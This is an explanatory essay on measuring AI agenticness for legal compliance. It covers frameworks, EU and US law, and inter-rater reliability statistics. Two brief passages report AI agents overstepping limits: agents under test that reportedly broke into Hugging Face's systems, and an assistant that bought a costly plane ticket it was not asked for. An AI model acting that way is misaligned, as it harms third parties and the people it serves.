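# Whether the agenticness of AI systems can be measured reliably enough for legal compliance

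## What agenticness means and why a law might need to measure it

Agenticness is the degree to which an AI system pursues goals on its own. A chatbot that answers a question and stops has little of it. A program has much more if it can take an instruction such as "deal with today's complaints", work out the steps and carry them out unsupervised. Researchers took up the word in the 2020s, when companies began to connect large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to web browsers, email accounts and payment systems. With these connections, a system can cause harm without a person acting on its output. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), a public database of such systems, contrasts a chatbot that writes malicious code, which does damage once a person runs it, with an agent that breaks into a website itself.

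A law might therefore require more supervision, testing or record-keeping for more agentic systems. Someone would then have to measure how agentic a given system is, and other people repeating the measurement would have to get the same result.

### The parts of a language-model agent

A language model takes in and produces text, but on its own it cannot open a customer's file or move money. Developers turn the model into an agent by adding a scaffold, ordinary software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A tool is any function that the scaffold can run when the model's output calls for it, such as a web search, a database query or a bank transfer. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent's tools determine both the actions it can take and the information it can get back.

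An online shop that sells household goods might use an agent for refunds. A customer complains that a 45-euro kettle has stopped working. The scaffold combines the complaint, the shop's written instructions and a list of available tools into one text and passes it to the model. The model outputs a request to look up the order. The scaffold runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, which now outputs a request to refund the customer 45 euros. The scaffold makes the payment, the model drafts an apology, the scaffold sends it, and the loop ends. The agent can pay refunds of up to 200 euros by itself, but larger ones need a clerk's approval.

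Some engineers call the scaffold a harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) is an attempt to clarify terms that practitioners use loosely. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic treat the two words as synonyms. They add that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the scaffold and the model working together, which matters more for measurement than the choice of word.

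Several companies are usually involved in supplying and running one agent. Legal texts commonly use the term "provider" for the company that develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and "deployer" for the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The shop is the deployer of the refund agent, and the software firm that sold it the agent is the provider. That firm may rent the model from an AI laboratory. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, divides the roles into model developer, system deployer and user. Its "system deployer" builds and operates the product, so it is closer to a provider in the legal sense.

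They also describe how these parties can share blame. In their example, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company running the product could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have refused to delegate purchasing. Control over the refund agent's agenticness is similarly divided. The laboratory determines how well the model plans, the software firm chooses the tools, and the shop sets the 200-euro limit.

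### Four characteristics

*The AI Agent Index* takes its account of agenticness from Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They call it "agency" and name four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination.

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal that its operators or designers give it, without a concrete specification of how to get there.
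- Directness of impact is the degree to which the system's actions affect the world with no human mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which the system behaves as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which designers have built or trained the system to make decisions that depend on one another over time, to make predictions over a long horizon, or both.

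Chan and colleagues use a literature review as an example. A researcher with a search engine types queries, opens papers, follows up bibliographies and writes the text. A more agentic system takes the topic and does the searching itself, so the researcher no longer needs to, or can, say which papers are relevant.

The refund agent has some of each characteristic. The shop's instructions specify when a refund is due, but the model has to interpret unclear complaints itself, which is underspecification. The agent can pay customers up to 200 euros without a clerk's involvement, which is directness of impact. Its behaviour fits the goal of settling complaints within the shop's policy, though that goal is hardly quantifiable unless the provider has tuned the agent to a figure such as the share of complaints closed. Its plans cover three or four steps and don't extend beyond the complaint.

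The list draws on principal-agent theory, a branch of economics about delegation. A principal gives a task to an agent who has different incentives and information, without telling the agent how to do it. Here, the shop is the principal and its software is the agent. Chan and colleagues use the word "agency" to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do, but they still hold humans accountable and insist that the comparison shifts no moral responsibility to the machine. A legal duty that depends on agenticness would likewise fall on the provider or the deployer.

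### Degrees and labels

Chan and colleagues decline to say where agency begins, because many disciplines use the word in different senses and confusion and disagreement are common. They list characteristics instead, and readers need only accept that a system with more of them has more agency. Shavit and colleagues came to a similar position by looking at the technology. They saw no clear line between "agents" and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and expected systems to keep advancing along several dimensions. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) also prefers a spectrum, and notes that the traditional definition of an agent, as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, is broad enough to include a thermostat.

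A pure scale gives no way to say which systems fall outside it. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, worries that policymakers will build on obsolete or incomplete definitions, and proposes three minimum requirements: a measurable effect on the environment, goal-directed behaviour that involves planning over several steps, and a record of the environment's state that persists between interactions. She places only systems that meet all three on her graded dimensions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) similarly sets a minimum of five required elements, which it describes as "a floor, not a score", and allows for degrees above it.

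The floor still requires judgments of degree. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* allows the five elements to be present as "partial structures", so someone has to judge how complete they must be. Bent requires the effect on the environment to be meaningful and persistent, which are also matters of degree.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had to draw a line, because a database either lists a system or leaves it out. Among other things, it required at least intermediate autonomy, the ability to make three tool calls reliably without help, write access to a computer together with a choice of tools, and versatility across related tasks. The refund agent makes three calls when it looks up an order, makes a payment and sends a message, and it writes to the shop's payment records. Versatility is harder to settle because, unlike the tool-call requirement, it gives assessors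 nothing to count. One assessor could see refunds as a single narrow function, while another could see them as a family of related tasks (faulty goods, late parcels, double charges).

The refund agent would not qualify for that index anyway, because Staufer and colleagues also excluded products confined to one domain. In the earlier edition, Casper and colleagues left out many customer-service products that their vendors called agentic. They also required a system to show a meaningfully higher degree of agency than ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 chatbot, and a statute that used such a benchmark would quickly become outdated.

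### Agency and autonomy

Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, which they define, following a definition from robotics, as the ability to operate without a human operator for a protracted period. Many factory robots can do this, but they work strictly inside the factory and their actions affect only the product they are making, so Chan and colleagues conclude that they are autonomous but lack agency. Autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact in their scheme and overlaps somewhat with the other three characteristics.

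The robot does not fit the paper's own definitions well. A welding robot scores high on directness of impact, since no human stands between the arm and the metal, but it lacks latitude because its programmers have specified every movement. Its confinement to the factory concerns how far its effects reach, which none of the four definitions covers. The paper also says the robot has no agency at all, despite rejecting a yes-or-no definition, and "very little" would have been more consistent. Distinguishing agency from autonomy is still useful. A scale of autonomy alone could put the welding robot above the refund agent, which has to stop and ask a clerk, even though only the refund agent has to interpret what a customer wants and choose what to do about it.

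Other papers separate agency from autonomy differently, or barely separate them. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably because autonomy was the only component of agency that varied in its experiments. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) treats directness of impact, independent execution and degree of user supervision as related terms for one faculty. An autonomy score from one paper therefore can't be compared with an agency score from another until someone has checked both definitions.

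### Systems that score high on one property only

A system can score high on any one of Chan and colleagues' characteristics and low on the others. A chatbot without tools that is asked for ideas for the shop's anniversary has almost complete latitude, but it changes nothing until a person acts on its answer. The welding robot has direct effects but no latitude. A fixed formula that calculates the most profitable price for each kettle and shows it to a manager has a clear, quantifiable objective but scores low on the other characteristics. A climate simulation that runs set equations a century forward scores high on long-term planning because the definition includes long-horizon predictions, though hardly anyone would call it an agent.

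Small changes in wording can change a system's score. For their index, Casper and colleagues restated long-term planning as reasoning about a problem, constructing a plan and executing it step by step, and the climate simulation scores nothing under that definition.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, found the same unevenness in real systems. They rated four systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions of their own: autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can change its environment, and how consequential that environment is), goal complexity and generality. The systems were AlphaGo (which plays the board game Go), Waymo's self-driving car and two language-model systems that newer ones have since replaced.

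| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude equals or exceeds both ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo on every dimension, and the Waymo car exceeds AlphaGo on every dimension. The other three pairs cannot be ranked without weighting the dimensions. For example, the car scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on three dimensions but lower on generality, so which is "more agentic" depends on how much weight generality receives. Measurement cannot determine that weight, so a legislature that wanted a single agenticness score would have to choose it. It could instead attach separate duties to separate properties. The scores are two people's own judgements of each system, and their paper says that the field has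 no standardised way of measuring even autonomy.

### What a graded law would need

The argument for using degrees of agenticness in law is that they would make regulation more proportionate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without gradations, regulators risk applying identical standards to very different agents, which burdens the harmless ones or leaves the dangerous ones with too little oversight. The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* likewise anticipates typologies that would help governments distinguish systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes autonomy certificates, which a third-party body would issue to developers, but leaves open how to evaluate an agent's autonomy.

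In the meantime, businesses have a financial incentive to make their systems more agentic. Chan and colleagues observe that a less agentic system needs more human intervention, which costs money. The shop, for example, saves clerks' time when it raises the refund limit. Users also influence how much autonomy an agent has. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions to learn how much autonomy people grant to agents and how that changes with experience. An assessor who examines only the product as it leaves the provider could miss the influence of both businesses and users.

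Two assessors could both read Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale correctly and still rate the same system differently. At level 3, a system performs most tasks independently but relies on human input for critical decisions. At level 4, it performs all tasks independently in certain circumstances, and a human keeps oversight when those circumstances do not hold. Suppose a shop's AI agent handles refunds below 200 euros by itself, and a clerk decides every refund above that amount. One assessor might pick level 3 because the clerk decides the larger refunds, while another might pick level 4 because the agent does everything by itself below 200 euros. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that continuous monitoring and a means of override may be necessary at level 4, so under a law built on this scale, the shop's costs could depend on which assessor it got.

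Suppose the two talk it over and settle on level 3. A month later the provider replaces the model with a newer one, and the shop raises the limit to 500 euros. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect changes in tools, memory or deployment to alter a system's profile even if the base model stays the same, and they see a case for reassessing each deployment regularly. Because agenticness is a matter of degree, it suits a law with graded requirements, but only if two assessors working separately would place the refund agent at the same point on the scale, and would agree again after the update.

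## How existing laws refer to autonomy, human involvement and tools

Legislators have so far mostly avoided placing AI systems on a scale of agenticness. The laws and bills that could apply to the refund agent base duties on the provider's intended use, the absence of a human from a decision, or the resulting harm. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared eleven regulatory and policy frameworks and found no binding legal definition of agentic AI in wide use. The closest thing to a duty based on degree is in an annex to the EU's AI Act, which makes a model's level of autonomy one of several factors in a case-by-case decision by the European Commission, the EU's executive.

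### Autonomy in the AI Act's definition

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. Most of its duties concern "AI systems", which Article 3(1) defines as machine-based systems designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". Such a system may adapt after deployment. It infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments.

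The Act does not list the "varying levels" of autonomy that Article 3(1) mentions, and a system acquires no new duties under that article by being more autonomous. Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, explains the phrase as some degree of independence from human involvement. Any degree is enough, so autonomy is a yes-or-no condition here. A chatbot and the refund agent both meet it. The fixed formula that suggests kettle prices probably falls outside the Act, but mainly because it infers nothing.

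The AI Act has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an online answer for companies, European Commission officials take the view that two existing definitions are enough to cover them, one for AI systems and one for general-purpose AI models, such as the model that the refund agent's provider rents. The usual rules for both therefore apply to agents. For example, an agent meant to deal with people has had to meet the Act's transparency rules since 2 August 2026, regardless of how much it decides by itself.

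### Intended purpose and the high-risk category

The Act's most demanding requirements for AI systems apply to those that Article 6 classifies as high-risk. A system can qualify as a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product law subjects to a third-party check. It can also qualify because its intended purpose matches a use listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education, essential services, law enforcement and migration. Neither route depends on how much the system does without supervision.

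Handling complaints about kettles is not on the list, so the refund agent is not high-risk, however large a refund it can pay by itself. Suppose the same shop buys a program that ranks job applicants, and a manager reads the ranking before inviting anyone. Recruitment is on the list, so this program is high-risk and subject to heavier duties than the refund agent, even though it is less agentic and changes nothing until the manager acts.

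The software firm's brochure could change the refund agent's classification more easily than a higher refund limit could. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider's own documents, including its instructions and sales materials, determine a system's intended purpose. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service does not help if the marketing promotes them. A firm that advertised its refund agent as an assistant for "every task in your business" might therefore be providing a high-risk system.

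The Commission published this draft in May 2026, took comments until 23 June and planned to adopt a final version afterwards. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A 2026 amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Commission's answer on agents gives these new dates and still uses the original definition of an AI system.

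### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Something closer to agenticness appears in the exemption from the high-risk category. Under Article 6(3), a system with a use listed in Annex III escapes the category if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
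- It improves the result of an activity that a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The first condition resembles low underspecification, because a narrow procedure leaves a system little to decide. The other three resemble low directness of impact, because a human judgement comes between the system's output and its effect on anyone. A program that only converts job applications into a common format could qualify, but the program that ranks applicants could not, because ranking people by their personal characteristics is profiling. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk.

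Each condition is formally a matter of yes or no, but the provider must initially judge what counts as "narrow", "preparatory" or "materially", which are all matters of degree. For example, a program might summarise each application in three sentences for the manager. One reader could call this preparatory, while another could point out that the manager now reads only the summary, so its wording influences who gets an interview.

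The draft guidelines also address agents here. According to the consultancy Management Solutions' summary, *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, they deny the exemption to complex configurations that materially influence high-risk decisions, and they treat human involvement and agentic systems as general questions of classification. The Commission can also add or modify conditions for the exemption through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, so it could in principle introduce a condition about autonomy without a full revision of the Act.

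### Where a degree of autonomy counts

The Act has separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". A model can qualify through its capabilities, which the Act presumes are sufficient if training used more than a certain amount of computation. The European Commission can also designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII. Point (e) of that annex refers to benchmarks and evaluations of what the model can do, including its level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. The Commission says these factors can be decisive.

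The annex treats autonomy as a matter of degree, since more autonomy counts more strongly towards designation, but it sets no unit of autonomy and no threshold at which the duties begin. The Commission also weighs autonomy together with other criteria, such as the model's size and its number of users. A laboratory therefore cannot look up in advance how autonomous its model may become before the Commission designates it. This vagueness matters less than it would in a rule that thousands of companies had to apply to themselves, because a single authority makes the decision and has to justify it.

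Point (e) also concerns the model, but much of an agent's autonomy comes from the scaffold. An evaluator could test the model with the tools its developer supplies, with a standard research scaffold, or with the most powerful scaffold anyone has built, and could reach a different conclusion about its autonomy each time. The annex does not specify which to use.

The duties that follow designation fall on the laboratory and include managing risks from the model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents. If the Commission designated the model behind the shop's refund agent, the shop would not be directly affected.

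### Laws on automated decisions

Data protection law covered automated decisions about people before AI law did. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them similarly significantly. One exception is when the person has given explicit consent, but the company must then offer human intervention and a chance to contest the decision.

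"Solely" makes human involvement a yes-or-no matter, but regulators and courts have had to consider how much involvement is enough. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that a token gesture does not count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that an automated credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The article can therefore apply to the score even when a lender's employee formally decides on the loan.

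Suppose the refund agent rejects the claim for the 45-euro kettle. No clerk took part, so the decision rests solely on automated processing. Whether the article applies then depends on how the refusal affects the customer, not on how much discretion the agent had. A lawyer could argue that the refusal denies the customer a legal right to a remedy for faulty goods. The shop could reply that 45 euros is too little to matter and that the customer can still complain or sue.

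Suppose a shop's AI agent recommends how to handle a complaint about a 300-euro coffee machine, and a clerk must confirm or overrule the recommendation. The clerk makes the decision if she reads the complaint, checks the order and sometimes overrules the agent. But an assessor might conclude that the agent decided if the clerk confirms two hundred recommendations in an hour. The software permissions are the same in both cases, so an assessor would need records of what the clerk does.

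California's privacy regulations contain a more detailed test. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. An assessor can check the person's authority in a job description and their knowledge in training records, but it is harder to prove that they analysed the output. The rules apply to significant decisions in fields such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare, so they do not cover the refund agent, whatever the clerk does.

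Obligations under Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act also depend on the field where a system is used. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) groups the Act with the EU AI Act as a law that bases obligations on risk and on a system's potential effect on areas such as education, insurance and employment. Both laws divide these obligations between developers and deployers, so a company has to know its system's purpose and its own role to determine which ones apply.

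### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a consumer protection regulation proposed on 11 November 2026, is the first EU proposal with rules specifically for shopping agents. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, gives the proposal's central definition: an "automated system" is software that can act and decide, with legal effects for its user such as concluding a contract, without needing a human to intervene.

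The definition depends on what the software can do. According to the recitals, a system under human oversight is still an automated system. *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, an article in the Czech trade magazine CIOtrends, adds that a shopping agent is still covered when its user approves every purchase. The definition is also independent of the AI Act's, and the law firm Bristows, cited in the article, thinks it could cover simple tools that follow fixed rules. A program that orders coffee filters whenever a sensor detects fewer than ten would then count, even though it interprets nothing and makes no plans.

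Article 26 of the proposal introduces degrees of autonomy. A trader that offers an automated system to consumers must have each consumer choose a setting at first use. The consumer can choose to confirm every contract, only contracts that meet certain criteria (such as exceeding a maximum price), or none. If the consumer chooses confirmation, the system must present key information before each commitment. The trader's duties therefore depend on how freely the system can act, but nobody has to measure that freedom because the consumer has selected it.

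If the provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has an interest in the merchant's sale, the agent must disclose this conflict of interest and ask for confirmation, even at the most autonomous setting. William Fry points out that a shop's own assistant might therefore never be able to buy without asking, because it naturally proposes the shop's own goods.

The refund agent would probably fall outside Article 26, because the shop uses it to settle complaints and does not offer it to customers as a tool for making contracts. A reordering assistant on the shop's website would be covered from the first day. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, which would apply twelve months after it enters into force. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) states that the AI Act prevails where the two conflict, and also mentions a ban on contractual or technical measures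 that undermine compliance.

### Status and harm as conditions in the United States

Two US Senate bills that name AI agents in their titles also don't use a scale of agenticness. Senator Mark Warner introduced one of them, the AI AGENT Act, on 21 July 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, it would let users appoint "custodial user agents" to shop, post or change account settings for them on large platforms. The agents would owe users duties similar to a trustee's, such as following instructions, avoiding self-dealing and keeping auditable records. Their providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection authority.

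The duties depend on a status that the user and the regulator grant. The bill covers agents that enter a platform through a dedicated interface, but it does not address agents that operate the user's own browser and appear to the platform as the user. Two shopping agents with the same model, tools and freedom to spend money could therefore have quite different legal positions because they connect to the platform differently. The bill was pending before a Senate committee when the firm wrote.

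Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that companies that build or run agents could face civil and criminal liability when the agents hack into other systems. A court applying such a rule would need to know what the agent did and who controlled it, but would not need a general score of how agentic the system was beforehand.

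The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that initiates an action or responds to electronic records without review or action by an individual. The definition is broad enough to cover both a website that sells goods and a language-model agent. Either can form contracts that bind the person or business using it, even if no human reviewed them.

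### Responsibility at every level of autonomy

Four British regulators, covering competition, financial services, data protection and communications, took a similar position on responsibility in a joint statement on agents in autumn 2026. Poultney (2026) reported on 2 November that they consider organisations that deploy autonomous agents to remain responsible for using them in compliance with existing law. A shop is therefore as responsible for a refund wrongly refused by its agent as for one wrongly refused by a clerk. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) adds that the regulators want businesses to consider how consumers give an agent permission to act and how they can put matters right afterwards.

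Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is voluntary, so no statutory duty depends on how a company classifies its agent. The country's general framework of 2020 has a "human-out-of-the-loop" category for systems that carry out decisions without human oversight or the option of a human override. The refund agent does not fit this category well, because it pays small refunds alone and waits for the clerk on large ones. A company using the 2020 framework would have to classify the two kinds of refund separately.

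### Whether a scale is the wrong idea

Osmond and Jego consider "levels of autonomy" a fallacy that the AI Act shares with other frameworks. They regard adding the scaffold's loop, which turns a language model into an agent, as a change in structure. They argue that a scale based on how much humans are present puts a chatbot and an agent with access to outside systems on one spectrum and hides the difference between them. They would rather regulators examine the instructions, permissions and technical barriers that developers choose.

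The last point is the strongest part of their case, since an assessor can read a permission in a configuration file. But the loop only separates agents from other software. The refund agent and an agent that manages all of a company's purchasing both run in loops, so a legislator who wants to treat them differently still needs a measure of degree. Osmond and Jego themselves make judgements of degree when they call a small model in a loop with write access to a database "highly agentic" and require "minimal human intervention" in their proposed definition.

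Their criticism also overstates the importance of the phrase in Article 3(1). No duty in the Act increases with the levels of autonomy mentioned there, so replacing the phrase with a description of the loop would leave the refund agent's obligations much the same. The objection is stronger against Annex XIII(e), which treats the level of autonomy as a property of the model and under which that level can affect the result.

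They also raise a problem with the division between provider and deployer. A shop that takes a freely available model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database has changed what the system can do, and they find no clear rule for who is then responsible for it. Article 25 of the Act partly addresses this by making a deployer take on the provider's obligations if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Giving a system more autonomy, such as a higher refund limit, without changing its low-risk purpose does not trigger that rule.

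The Commission's position that the existing definitions suffice is convincing on coverage, because agents are AI systems and a special definition would invite disputes about where agents begin. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) accept that the Act applies to agents in principle but criticise what its duties require in practice. For example, people must be able to stop a high-risk system, but an agent may already have placed an order that no one can reverse. The accuracy rules assume that a task has a correct answer, but tasks such as allocating housing assistance often don't have one. A better definition of autonomy would not fix either problem. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary and has invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

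Private contracts already use finer distinctions than the statutes. Mayer Brown advises companies to set an agent's autonomy separately for each workflow, because one agent can have different levels for different tasks. A contract can require approval before an action, supervision by someone who can override the agent, or only a check of samples afterwards. For the refund agent, the shop and the software firm could agree to check samples of refunds up to 200 euros and require approval for larger ones. In a dispute about whether the agent had kept to its level, they would first check the payment records.

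## What a measurement must achieve before a legal duty rests on it

Payment records can settle a dispute about the refund agent's 200-euro limit because everyone who reads them finds the same amounts. An agenticness score depends more on the assessor's judgement. Before legislators attach duties to such a score, they need to know its reliability (how consistently repeated measurements of the same thing give the same result) and its validity (how well it reflects the property it should measure). They also have to decide how the law will treat a company whose score is in doubt.

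### Reliability

Reliability takes different forms, depending on what varies between two measurements:

- Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which different assessors give the same system the same score.
- Test-retest reliability is the degree to which an unchanged system gets the same score at a later date.
- Parallel-forms reliability is the degree to which different versions of a test give the same score. For example, two sets of invented complaints of equal difficulty should lead to the same score for the refund agent.

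A measure can do well on one of these and badly on another. A strict assessor might give the refund agent a 7 every month while a lenient colleague gives it a 5. Each assessor is consistent over time, but the two disagree. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, distinguishes systematic errors from random ones. Random errors tend to cancel out over many ratings, but the strict assessor's extra points stay in the average.

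A different score indicates poor reliability only if the system has stayed the same. If the shop raises the refund limit to 500 euros, the score for directness of impact should go up. Assessors therefore need a record of the model, scaffold, tools and limits at each measurement to tell a change in the system from a measurement error.

### Validity

A score can be perfectly reliable and still be invalid. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes an automatic grader that checks whether an answer to "What is the capital of France?" contains the word "Paris". The grader accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time. The paper also cites a benchmark in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks.

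An agenticness score could fail in the same way. Suppose assessors measure directness of impact by counting an agent's tools. Any two who count correctly will agree. But an agent with twelve tools for searching catalogues would score higher than the refund agent with three, even though the search agent can't change anything and the refund agent can pay out money.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two threats to validity. A measure may cover only part of the property, as the tool count does by leaving out what each tool can change. It may also be affected by something irrelevant. An assessor who works from the provider's documents might rate a system as more agentic because those documents describe it more enthusiastically.

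Nobody can check a score against a system's true agenticness, so the evidence for validity has to be indirect. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* lists several kinds, following a framework by Jacobs and Wallach. A valid score covers all relevant aspects of the property, correlates with other measures of it, and predicts related observable facts. For example, a system with a high score for directness should make a large share of its payments without a clerk's approval. Caban adds that a score should not correlate with unrelated things, such as the length of the provider's documentation.

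Each property needs its own evidence. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) criticises researchers for treating different evaluations of agents as interchangeable measures of "success". An agent that gives a refund to a customer who isn't entitled to one has dealt with the complaint but broken the shop's policy. Similarly, evidence that a rubric measures directness of impact would not show that it measures underspecification.

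### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two auditors separately rate 100 systems as above or below a legal threshold, with these results:

| | Auditor B: above | Auditor B: below |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor A: above | 20 | 10 |
| Auditor A: below | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 systems, so their raw agreement is 0.80. But they would have agreed on many of them by luck. Each auditor says "above" for 30 systems and "below" for 70. If both had handed out their labels at random in those proportions, they would both have said "above" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of cases and both "below" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

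kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. These auditors achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Researchers often describe kappa values in words, but they use different scales. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently observers classify broken upper arms, uses a well-known scale on which 0.52 is "moderate", but describes the categories as arbitrary. *A Test of Reliability*, a study of physicians' diagnoses, uses a scale on which 0.52 is "weak". The 0.52 is also uncertain. With 100 systems, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.71.

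Kappa also depends on how common each rating is. Suppose the auditors again split on 20 systems, ten each way, but both say "above" for only 2 and "below" for 78. Raw agreement is still 0.80, but chance agreement rises to 0.79 and kappa falls to 0.05. The low value is informative here, because each auditor rated 12 systems "above" and the other agreed on only two of them. But this dependence makes kappas from different samples hard to compare. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing them across studies at all.

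### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Cohen's kappa is designed for two auditors who both rate every system. Its basic form treats all disagreements as equally serious. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale from 0 to 5, ratings of 3 and 4 would count as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 0 and 5. Weighted kappa solves this problem for two auditors.

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among auditors. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of auditors, allows for missing ratings, and can give more weight to larger disagreements. It would suit a regulator whose twenty auditors each examine only some of the systems.

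Statisticians often use the intraclass correlation to measure the reliability of continuous scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things rated. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health, and the overall intraclass correlation was 0.269. This means only about 27% of the variation reflected differences between the responses, while the rest came from disagreement and measurement error. Much of the disagreement was systematic because the experts held different views of what AI should do in this field, so clearer instructions alone might not have removed it.

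Some versions of the intraclass correlation measure only whether auditors rank systems consistently. A legal threshold needs the version that measures absolute agreement. If one auditor always scores a point higher than another, the two will rank systems identically but put different systems above the threshold.

The customary cut-offs for these coefficients are conventions. Caban reports that Krippendorff treats an alpha of 0.80 as the standard for reliable conclusions and 0.667 as the minimum for tentative ones. Caban proposes 0.67 for exploratory research, 0.70 for scoring safety and risk, and 0.80 for scores that determine legal compliance. A stricter standard makes sense for decisions with greater consequences, but no calculation shows that a legal duty becomes fair at exactly 0.80.

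A fixed cut-off also does not account for how much the systems in the sample differ. Suppose the auditors' errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the systems' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the intraclass correlation is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80. If the systems are more alike, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation falls to 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50, even though the auditors are just as accurate.

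### Error near the threshold

An agreement coefficient summarises a whole sample, but a legal duty depends on the result for one system. Suppose agenticness is scored from 0 to 10 and a duty applies above 6. If auditors' errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, about two thirds of their scores fall within a point of the true value.

If the refund agent's true score is 5.5, an auditor will put it above the line whenever the auditor overestimates it by more than half a point, which happens 31% of the time. Two independent auditors disagree when exactly one of them makes this error, which has a probability of 2 × 0.31 × 0.69, or 43%.

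| True score | Chance that an auditor rates it above 6 | Chance that two auditors disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 4% |
| 5 | 16% | 27% |
| 5.5 | 31% | 43% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 84% | 27% |
| 8 | 98% | 4% |

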